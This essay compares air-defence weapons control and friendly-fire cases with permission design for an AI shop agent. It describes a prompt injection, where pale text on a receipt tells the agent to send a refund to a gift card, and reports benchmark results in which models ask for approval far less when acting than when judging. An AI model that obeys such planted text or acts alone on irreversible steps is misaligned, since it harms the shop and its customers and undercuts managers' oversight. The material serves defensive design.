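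If the agent could not ask, it would act whenever (1 − q)H was less than qD, that is, when q was above H/(H + D). The threshold would be about 0.33 for the refund and 0.9996 for the deletion. Being able to ask raises the thresholds to 0.8 and 0.99996, so an agent that can reach a manager should act on its own less often than one that can't.

The threshold for acting without asking, 1 − c/H, does not depend on the loss from not acting. If the slow checkout were costing the shop £2,000 instead of £20, the agent should ask even when deletion looked very unlikely to be right, but it would need to be just as certain before deleting the accounts without asking. Urgency justifies acting alone only if waiting for the answer itself causes a large loss, which raises c.

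The calculation uses averages, so it can allow a small chance of a disastrous loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a separate limit on the probability of serious harm. Suppose the shop could not survive a £50,000 loss and allowed at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of one. At q = 0.99997, the deletion would have an expected cost of £1.50, less than the £2 cost of asking. But the chance of disaster would be 3 in 100,000, so the agent would have to ask.

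### Settling the answer in advance

There are good reasons for people to set the statuses beforehand rather than have the agent estimate q each time. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on AI agents in May with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CyberScoop reports that under the guidance, system designers, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. According to TechInformed, the agencies want approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records.

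Experiments support this division of labour. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios about files, calendars, messages and purchases. In one version, the model saw a proposed action and judged whether to take it, ask the user or refuse. In another, it carried out the task itself with simulated tools. On the same 48 scenarios, every model asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, asked 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% when acting. The two versions differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a model's sensible answers about when to ask are weak evidence that it will ask.

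The same research found that three of the models made the right choice in at least 97% of cases when a written policy specified what to do. These cases were simple and mostly synthetic, and a rule about "suspicious accounts" would be harder to apply than one about refunds under £20. Even so, the shop would do better to write down that deletions need approval than to tell the agent to be careful with them.

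Pochampally also compared pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature. Models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. There were only twelve pairs for each feature, and some of the reversibility pairs differed in other ways too. Still, the finding suggests that written rules are especially necessary for emails, because nobody can take them back and models may not treat an audience as a reason to hesitate.

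With these considerations in mind, the shop might assign the following statuses. The agent may prepare any of these actions freely.

| Action | Limits | Status for carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the checkout | 2 to 5 a.m. | Tight, on the permitted list |
| Restart the checkout | Any other time | Hold |
| Refund a double charge | Up to £20 | Tight, on the permitted list |
| Make any other refund | None | Hold |
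| Delete customer records | Any number | Hold |
| Email a customer about their own order | Approved templates only | Tight, on the permitted list |
| Email all customers | None | Forbidden |

No action in the table is in the free tier. That tier makes sense where even an unforeseen action could do little damage, such as on a test copy of the website with no real customer data.

### Why a gunner often cannot ask

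Asking permission is useful only if the answer arrives in time. A battery under centralised control requests permission for each target, but a missile may leave no time for that. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that authority to engage ballistic missiles should go to the lowest practical level because decisions must be made so fast. If the missile would land before the answer came, asking would be as harmful as holding fire, and the crew's only real choices would be to fire without asking or to hold fire.

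The crew should fire when q, the probability that the target is hostile, is above H/(H + D), where H is the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft and D is the harm from letting an attacker through. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If letting the attacker through would be nine times as bad, it falls to 0.1. The Joint Chiefs similarly say that in a mass attack that may involve weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to accept less certain identification and a greater risk of friendly fire so that fewer attackers get through. A commander makes this choice for the crew in advance by ordering weapons free or weapons tight.

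An agent can usually wait for an answer. A refund is worth almost as much in the morning as at midnight, and the agent can do other work in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically and divides the drawbacks of asking into the interruption, the time somebody spends answering and the delay to the task. An agent with plenty of work that doesn't depend on the answer may therefore do well to ask early.

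The agent can also look for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it succeeds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an engineer made a note about importing the new customer list, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding the note if it exists. Wang and colleagues' formula gives the first search a 25% chance of success, the second a 17% chance if the first fails, and the third a 10% chance if both fail. Each failure makes it more likely that there is no note, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

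The cost of asking also depends on who else is asking. When several agents share one manager, a question that an agent could have answered for itself may delay a more important one. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks each agent's question separately is always best. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, their method, which takes the other tasks into account, cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask. They assume every answer is correct. A shop with one agent can probably treat c as constant during working hours, but in a company with fifty agents, c changes with what the other agents are asking.

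Even for one agent, c is different at night. Waking an engineer might cost £50, and the shop might lose another £300 in sales before the engineer has studied the evidence, making c £350. If a mistaken deletion would cost £50,000 and leaving the accounts alone until morning would cost £2,000, the agent should ask when q is between 0.175 and 0.993. If waiting until morning would cost only £20, the agent should wait and ask at nine, unless it is more than 99.96% certain that the deletion is right.

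Some incidents put an agent in much the same position as the gunner. If a malicious program were copying customers' card details, it would steal more of them every minute the agent waited for a reply. The shop would therefore need to decide beforehand what the agent may do.

### Harmless steps that add up

Judging each action separately can miss the harm that many actions do together. A £10 refund with a 90% chance of being right easily passes the cost test. But if the agent issues 5,000 of these refunds in a night, it pays out £50,000, as much as the harm from the mistaken deletion.

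If the mistakes were independent, about 500 refunds would be wrong and the shop would lose £5,000, which is less than the £10,000 it would cost to ask about every refund. The greater danger is a single fault that affects all the refunds. A corrupted payment log might make every order look like a double charge, and then nearly all 5,000 refunds would be wrong.

Limits on totals deal with this problem. Suppose the engineers put the chance of such a fault at 1 in 100. Once the night's refunds reach £200, the expected loss from the fault is £2, the same as the cost of asking. So the agent should stop after 20 refunds and have somebody look at the batch. The shop could also limit how many records the agent changes in an hour, or how many emails it sends.

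*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a related result with a model in which errors spread through actions that nobody has reviewed. Let a be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action taken on its own, and β a measure of how strongly errors spread. The expected cost per action is then

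(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa).

If errors don't spread, β is zero, and the best policy is to review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when h is less than c. If they do spread and h is less than c, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), as long as that is no more than 1. In the book's example, the harm is a third of the cost of review and the best share is 0.78, so somebody should check about a fifth of the actions even though each one looks too minor to be worth checking. That share depends on β, which a shop would find hard to measure.

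Totals don't help when the harm comes from a particular combination of actions. Reading a customer's address and emailing a supplier are each harmless, but an agent that does both may reveal the address to the supplier. Waghmare and Sufi handle this with a guard that records what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard assigns R4 to every action that could send data out, unless all the recipients are on an approved list.

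The guard was tested on recordings of agents at work, some of which contained instructions planted by an attacker. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and the harmful action could be identified. The guard would have required approval for all 29 of these actions, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that distinguished only between reading and writing. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval only nine more times than the simpler rule, 1,904 instead of 1,895. All eleven extra catches came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak out. The recordings can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal, but the small number of additional requests is encouraging.

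An earlier step can also change whether a later one is reversible. The shop might let the agent delete a few duplicate accounts because the nightly backup contains them, and separately let it delete old backups when the disk is full. If the agent does both, nobody can recover the accounts. *POLAR* (2026) describes a check that searches for a way to reverse a whole sequence of actions. The result combines an outright block with a running total of what the reversal would fail to recover. A step with effects outside the system counts as completely irreversible.

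How often such sequences occur is unknown. Anthropic could examine its customers' tool calls only one at a time, so its 0.8% figure leaves out harm that builds up over several calls. Anthropic also notes that approving every step becomes less practical as tasks grow longer, and combinations are most likely in long tasks. The shop would therefore do better to have the software track totals and risky combinations than to expect a manager to notice them across separate requests.

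### Permissions that have no ranking

Permissions set separately for each kind of action often can't be ranked, even though the words "free", "tight" and "hold" suggest an order. Suppose the shop's daytime setting lets its agent give refunds of up to £200 but not change the database, while the night setting limits refunds to £20 but lets the agent correct customer records. The daytime setting is looser on refunds and stricter on the database, so neither setting is more permissive overall.

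Sets of permissions can be arranged in a partial order, in which one set is below another only if it is no more permissive in any respect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* defines permissions this way and notes that a change may narrow some permissions while widening others. Likewise, an air defence force that moves from weapons tight for everything to weapons free for missiles and weapons hold for aircraft becomes neither stricter nor more permissive overall.

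This is a valid objection to any scheme that gives each agent a single level. A manager who moved the shop's agent "down" from the daytime setting to the night one, perhaps after a run of bad refunds, would give it access to customer records. The shop could rank the settings by the most money the agent could lose under each, but that ranking would not show what the agent could access.

The statuses are more useful as settings for separate parts of the work. Within one part, moving from free to tight always removes permissions, provided free already allowed everything on the permitted list. Hold is not always stricter than tight, because a manager may approve an action that tight would refuse. If the shop wants a setting certain to be stricter than two others, it can allow only what they both allow. Combining the daytime and night settings this way would allow refunds of up to £20 and no database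 changes.

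## How air defence identifies a target, and how it goes wrong

To weigh the harm of firing against the harm of holding fire, a crew must estimate how likely a target is to be hostile. That estimate comes from identification, the process of assigning each radar track to a category. Under weapons tight, the category largely determines whether the crew may fire, so one wrong label can permit it to fire on a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

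### Who decides what an aircraft is

The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the term "identification authority" for the power to assign a category. It is separate from commit and engagement authority, although all three can pass down the same chain of command. The area air defence commander sets the identification policy and normally leaves officers at the tactical level to carry it out, provided they can identify aircraft in real time. NATO doctrine on airspace control also recognises AWACS aircraft, which carry a large radar, as an identification authority.

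An officer with identification authority can influence who gets shot at without the power to order an attack. Under weapons tight, changing a track's label from unknown to hostile allows every battery under that order to attack it. Under weapons free, changing a label from friendly to unknown has the same effect.

The joint force commander approves the criteria for each category, and may change them as an operation moves from one phase to the next. A decision tree called the identification matrix turns the criteria into steps. A much simplified version might look like this:

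1. If there is positive evidence that the aircraft is friendly, label it friendly.
2. If not, but there is good evidence that it belongs to neither side, label it neutral.
3. If not, but the evidence meets the criteria for an enemy, label it hostile.
4. Otherwise, label it unknown.

Crews keep using the matrix while the track remains in the area, so an aircraft can change category with new evidence. The Joint Chiefs note that an object not identified as friendly may need further assessment, based on its position, the rules of engagement and the weapons control status. An aircraft must meet separate criteria before anyone calls it hostile, so failing the friendly test is not enough.

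### Methods of identification

Positive identification uses physical or electronic evidence about the aircraft itself. Another pilot may fly close enough to see it, radar may have followed it since it left a known base, or its transponder may return a code. Controllers can also match a radar contact with a position that its pilot reports over an authenticated radio link. Physical and electronic evidence is the best kind, but an observer can misread it or match it to the wrong aircraft.

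In procedural identification, crews judge whose side an aircraft is on by whether it follows the published rules of the airspace, such as keeping to a certain route, height or time. They assume it is friendly while it follows the rules, but may assume it is hostile if it breaks them and nobody has positively identified it. Both assumptions can be wrong, because an enemy pilot who has learned the safe route can fly along it, and a friendly pilot with a damaged aircraft may take the shortest way home. The Joint Chiefs allow commanders to rely on this method when they lack positive identification, but expect it to lead to more mistakes.

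Some weapon systems, including the Patriot and ships with the Aegis combat system, can identify tracks automatically. The software applies its criteria without human review, which saves time when there are too many tracks for the crew to handle. According to the Joint Chiefs, it can also lead to attacks on friendly or civilian aircraft, or protect an enemy by mistake. Any error in the criteria will recur every time an aircraft fits them.

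Formation assessment applies the identity of one aircraft to others that appear to be flying with it. The Joint Chiefs call this "guilt by association", but it can also lead defenders to treat an enemy aircraft as friendly if it slips in behind a group of returning friendly aircraft. They advise care in deciding how close together aircraft must be to count as a formation. The shop's agent would run a similar risk if it found that ten of the 40,000 accounts were malicious and deleted the rest because they were created in the same hour.

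### What a missing reply shows

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station, ship or aircraft sends a query, and a transponder on the unidentified aircraft answers with a code. An enemy can't easily produce the right encrypted code, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

Despite its name, the system cannot identify a foe. An enemy aircraft will usually not answer, but neither will a friendly one whose transponder is broken or has been accidentally switched off, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* explains. The equipment that sends the query or displays the answer may also be faulty. An aircraft that appears not to answer may therefore be friendly, just as an unsigned message to the shop's agent may still come from a manager.

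The chance that an aircraft that doesn't reply is hostile depends on how often the equipment fails and how many hostile aircraft there are. Suppose a battery tracks 200 aircraft in a day, of which 4 are hostile and cannot fake a reply. The transponder check fails for 2% of the 196 friendly aircraft, or about 4. All 192 aircraft that reply correctly are friendly, but so are about half of the 8 that don't.

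Under weapons free, the crew may fire on all 8 aircraft, within the rules of engagement. The check correctly identifies 98% of friendly aircraft, but a target that fails it is about as likely to be friendly as hostile, because friendly aircraft outnumber hostile ones by 49 to 1. The 2% of friendly aircraft that fail the check are about as many as all the hostile aircraft.

Suppose the battery has a second test, perhaps a radar that recognises types of aircraft. It flags 90% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1% of friendly ones. Under weapons tight, the crew treats an aircraft as hostile only if it gives no valid reply and the second test flags it. If the two tests fail independently, the average daily results are as follows.

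| | Weapons free | Weapons tight |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft the crew may attack | 4 | 3.6 |
| Friendly aircraft the crew may attack | 3.9 | 0.04 |
| Share of permitted targets that are friendly | About 50% | About 1% |
| Hostile aircraft the crew must leave alone | 0 | 0.4 |

Over 25 such days, weapons free would expose 98 friendly aircraft to attack, while weapons tight would expose one. But under weapons tight, the defenders would not attack 10 of the 100 hostile aircraft.

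Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much damage those 10 could do. Only about 9% of the silent aircraft that the second test does not flag are hostile. Firing on them would make sense only if letting an attacker through were nearly ten times as bad as shooting down a friend. That might be true if the attackers carried nuclear weapons, but probably not if each carried one small bomb.

Most of the improvement comes from combining the tests. If the crew used only the second test on all 200 aircraft, the test would flag 3.6 hostile aircraft and 2 friendly ones, and 35% of the permitted targets would be friendly.

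The assumption of independence also matters. An electrical fault might disable an aircraft's transponder and force it off its planned route, making it fail the flight-path test too. If that second test wrongly flagged half of the friendly aircraft with failed transponders, the friendly share would again be 35%. The shop's agent would make the same kind of mistake if it counted "no orders" and "no logins" as independent signs that an account was fake, since an account that an engineer had just imported would have neither.

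### Iran Air 655 and the Black Hawks

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had been pursuing Iranian gunboats. Its crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter preparing to attack, according to *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) by ADST, an American diplomatic history association.

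The belief that Flight 655 was a military aircraft began with a real signal from another plane. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an official US Navy history, describes how an operator picked up a military IFF reply from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport Flight 655 was leaving, and attributed it to the airliner. The ship soon detected the airliner's own civil reply, but the officer coordinating the ship's air defence knew that Iranian military aircraft sent both kinds, so the civil reply did not change the officer's mind.

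A sailor then checked the published flight schedule and reported that no flight was due. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late. The airliner also did not answer repeated radio challenges, which the ship's crew could take as another sign of hostility.

Some of the procedural evidence suggested that the aircraft was civilian. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation found that the airliner was climbing and had stayed inside its air corridor. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had initially said that it was diving and outside the corridor. Once the crew had recorded a military reply, though, they had to weigh each new fact against what looked like positive identification.

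A stricter status would probably not have saved the airliner. The crew thought it had identified a hostile aircraft, so weapons tight would have allowed it to fire. It also thought the ship was about to come under attack, so it could have claimed self-defence under weapons hold. A rule requiring someone to resolve the conflict between the military and civil replies might have helped more, if there had been time to apply it.

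In April 1994, American fighter jets shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The pilots had flown past the helicopters to identify them and mistaken them for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-designed type. Visual identification counts as positive identification, but a brief look at an unfamiliar shape can be worse than no look, because a pilot who was unsure can become confident in a wrong identification.

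The US Government Accountability Office later reviewed the Air Force's investigation and identified a chain of failures in command, communication, coordination and aircraft identification, according to Abraham (2026), in *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft*. Weapons tight would have allowed the attack, because the pilots had identified the helicopters as hostile. Unless the pilots claimed self-defence, weapons hold would have required an order from someone who might have known that friendly helicopters were in the area. But because command and coordination had also failed, that person might well have approved the attack.

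### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defence, they had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions.

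The Tornado was returning to base on 22 March when a battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery's crew had been following its self-defence rules. The Royal Air Force's inquiry found several contributory causes, including a failure of the Tornado's IFF and very wide criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile.

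The Patriot's software classified the track using its speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, among other things. According to *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, the software's criteria covered missiles from all over the world. The crew queried the aircraft's IFF and followed the correct procedures. The battery destroyed the Tornado three minutes after the software classified it as a missile.

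The American investigation also found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. It concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists those rules of engagement among the contributory factors, along with the battery's IFF procedures, firing doctrine, crew training and autonomous operation. Both findings can be true, because the crew may have correctly followed rules that were flawed.

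The battery treated the F/A-18 as an incoming ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board. The board found that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents, but it identified several general problems. The encrypted form of IFF then in use, Mode IV, "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The links between air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

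The board considered that design suitable for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles. In 30 days, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. At the invented error rates from the 200-aircraft example, 2% of those sorties would give no valid reply and the second test would wrongly flag 1% of that group, so about 8 friendly aircraft would look hostile. The test would also correctly flag about 8 of the 9 missiles. Because friendly sorties so outnumbered missiles, about half of the permitted targets under weapons tight would be friendly, the same share as under weapons free in the original example.

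The batteries fired on nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were against friends. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. There were many more opportunities for error than sorties, because several of the about 60 Patriot units could observe the same aircraft. The board estimated that there may have been millions of these observations, so even a very rare fault could lead to a death.

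Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the Los Angeles Times that with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". But a crew who accepted this would still have fired on the Tornado, because their screen showed the plane as a missile.

Putting the batteries under weapons hold would not obviously have prevented either shootdown, since both crews believed a missile was coming. The crew that shot down the Tornado was already acting under self-defence rules, which still apply under hold. The F/A-18 case is less certain, since a battery under hold might have had to wait for an order if the supposed ballistic missile was heading somewhere else. The board recommended repairing IFF, giving friendly aircraft safe return corridors, sharing more information between systems and giving operators more control. Each of these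 would improve identification or the chance of correcting a mistake, whatever the weapons control status.

In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it, endangering the crew.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg fired at another F/A-18 about a minute later and missed, and that it also targeted a third but did not fire.

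The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles that night. The Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew had previously labelled both jets that it fired on as "unknown". Observers on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so any remaining track looked suspicious.

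The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. Among other faults, it showed outdated replies and didn't display replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted form that NATO has made its standard for aircraft entering a theatre of operations. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also failed repeatedly. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat centre and didn't know about the IFF fault.

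This ignorance made the missing replies look far more informative than they were. In the 200-aircraft example, where the check fails for 2% of friendly aircraft, a silent aircraft is hostile about half the time. If a fault on the ship hid half of all friendly replies, 98 friendly aircraft would appear silent along with the 4 hostile ones, and a silent aircraft would be hostile only about 4% of the time. A crew that knew about the fault could have given a missing reply much less weight.

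The investigation found several pieces of data indicating that the aircraft were friendly, which could have corrected the mistake. It judged that the captain was wrong to fire given all the information available, The War Zone reports. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to insufficient joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that the captain's subordinates did not challenge the error strongly enough.

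After the first shot, somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch gave no order to cease fire.

Weapons tight would have protected the jets only while they remained "unknown". Once the crew had decided the jets were missiles, weapons tight would have allowed the crew to fire, and under weapons hold the captain could have invoked self-defence. A stricter status might still have helped if it had made the crew ask what evidence justified reclassifying an unknown track as hostile. In the terms of the 200-aircraft example, the crew needed a second test that did not depend on the same faulty equipment.

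### The losses of 2026

On the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

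The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that, according to unnamed officials, a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired on the F-15Es soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, so the failure to identify the F-15Es is hard to explain. The Joint Chiefs warn that forces from different countries may have a "patchwork" of identification systems. This could explain the failure, but there is no public evidence that it did.

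Weapons tight would have forbidden the attack if the Kuwaiti pilot fired because the F-15Es had not identified themselves, but not if the pilot had identified them as Iranian.

Even less is known about an American F-16 whose pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iran had launched drones and missiles at commercial ships and American forces. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reports that the US military has preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". An American official told the Associated Press that US forces had fired on the F-16, according to Abraham, but it is unclear whether they hit it. Nobody can say whether a stricter weapons control status would have stopped the attack without knowing what the other crew thought it was shooting at.

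## Verifying who is instructing the agent and what they meant

The crews in those incidents misjudged what was in the air and, as far as is known, had not been sent false orders. Air defence forces must guard against forged orders, but an order normally reaches a battery from a known post over channels the force controls, so most of the doubt is about the target.

Most of the uncertainty for the shop's agent is about its instructions. It can look up exact records of payments and customer accounts, but its instructions arrive as text, mixed with text from customers, websites and log files. Before acting on an instruction, the agent needs to check that it is genuine, that the sender is authorized to give it, and that the action is what the sender wanted.

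Suppose a manager tells the agent to deal with the day's refund requests. One customer writes that the checkout charged £18 twice for order 4417, and attaches a receipt. The receipt has an instruction at the bottom, in grey text too pale for most people to notice, to send the refund to a gift card ending in 9302 because the customer's card has expired. The instruction appears to come from the shop's finance team, but nobody in finance wrote it.

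Five checks apply to this request, covering the sender, the powers the sender delegated, the source of each instruction, the purpose of the request, and the object the agent is about to act on. Some of these checks do not catch the hidden line.

### Authenticating the sender

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, which confirms who somebody is, from authorisation, which determines what that person may do. The manager logged in with a password and a code from a phone, so the agent can be fairly sure that the instruction to handle refunds came from the manager's account. The customer also logged in before uploading the receipt. Nobody logged in as the finance team, so the only evidence that the line about the gift card came from them is its own wording.

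A valid login, like a correct identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, is strong evidence. It shows which account sent an instruction, but someone else may be using that account with a stolen password or on the manager's unlocked computer. A missing login, like a missing reply, proves much less. The agent shouldn't act on a message from someone who only claims to be a manager, but it needn't treat the message as an attack.

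The payment service must also be able to distinguish an agent from a person. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), people commonly share their own passwords with agents. If the shop's manager did this, the payment log would list every refund under the manager's name, and nobody could tell later which ones the agent had made. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

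Many agents instead use an API key, a secret code that a service accepts in place of a login. The key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who copies it from a log or settings file can use it. NIST recommends short-lived credentials and methods that tie a credential to its holder, such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. Under this method, the agent signs each request with a private key that it never shares. A thief who copies only the credential can't produce the signature. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access credentials.

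When two agents deal with each other, each needs to authenticate the other. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent that submits claims to an insurer's agent. Without authentication, an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name, or the insurer's agent might reject genuine ones as suspicious.

### What the sender delegated

Knowing that the manager sent the request doesn't establish that the agent may pay refunds, or how large they may be. South and colleagues propose to record this in a credential that other services can check. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. It works in four steps:

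1. The manager logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token describing the manager.
2. The manager registers the agent, which has a token of its own describing what it is.
3. The manager signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The payment service verifies the tokens before it accepts a refund from the agent.

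The shop's delegation token might allow refunds of double charges, up to £20 each, until six that evening. Nobody can raise the limit without invalidating the manager's signature, and anyone who stole the token would have only a few hours to use it.

A signature can't give the manager authority they don't have. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks an agent's authority against the same organisational record that governs human staff. If the shop let junior managers approve refunds of up to £50, a junior manager's token for a £500 refund would fail even if the signature were genuine.

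South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "handle double charges", from limits on resources, such as particular databases or functions. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because resources are easy to list. Task limits are easier to write in plain language, but a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts. South and colleagues therefore advise against relying on plain language alone, and suggest having a language model turn a written instruction into precise rules, which the person then reviews and corrects.

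Delegation is harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November 2026, covers credentials that tie authority to a single call. It also covers macaroons, which are tokens whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. If the shop's agent asked a second agent to read the receipts, it could pass on a token that allowed only reading orders. The second agent would see the line about the gift card but couldn't pay anyone.

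NIST is still working out its advice on delegation to agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and convey the intent behind that action. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. A blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. NCCoE is still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" for "super intelligence". For now, the shop would have to build on existing login standards.

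The £18 refund is within the manager's limits whichever card it goes to, so sending it to the gift card passes this check. The token proves that the manager gave the agent the power to make this kind of refund, but not that the agent is making this one on the manager's behalf.

### The confused deputy

A program with valid authority can end up using it for the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The company wanted statistics on how customers used the compiler, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory.

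Customers could also tell the compiler where to put debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the file. Tymshare lost its billing information, although every permission was valid and, according to Hardy, the code had been correct when the programmers wrote it.

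The compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers might have had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which authority to use. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file grew to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

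Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

The shop's agent is the same kind of deputy, because it gets its power to pay refunds from the shop and the details of each refund from customers. The shop could apply Hardy's idea by giving the agent a refund tool with no field for a destination. The agent would select a payment, and the tool would return the money to the card used for it. Even if the hidden line confused the agent, no money would go to the gift card.

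### Ranking principals

A language model is especially prone to this confusion because it takes in instructions and data as a single stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent mistakes them for its principal's. The line in the receipt is an example. NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents in November and is taking comments until 18 December.

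AI companies try to make models give some sources more weight than others. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order is not strict, and users keep some protections that an operator can't remove. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is more formal. It ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users', and those ranked higher override those ranked lower.

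The two companies' documents agree that an instruction in a file or a tool's output, such as the receipt, has no authority of its own and that the model should treat it as information. But a principal can choose to rely on such material. If the manager told the agent to follow the steps in a supplier's manual, those steps would be authorised within that task.

Under both documents, however, a customer who chats directly with the agent would normally count as a user, and so as a low-ranking principal. This could cause trouble for the shop, which doesn't want customers to instruct the agent at all. The shop should therefore pass customers' messages to the agent as material to read, and tell it explicitly that the messages carry no authority. The shop also has to decide for itself whether a manager outranks an engineer, since a general ranking of developers and users doesn't settle disputes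 between employees.

Training a model to respect a ranking reduces successful injections but doesn't guarantee that none will work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Such attackers get far more attempts than an enemy pilot does. If a model ignores 99% of hidden instructions and an attacker tries 100 variations that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

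### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted material directly. A quarantined model reads that material but can only return values, such as a number or a name. The system does not depend on a model recognising an attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) traces the two-model arrangement to the programmer Simon Willison.

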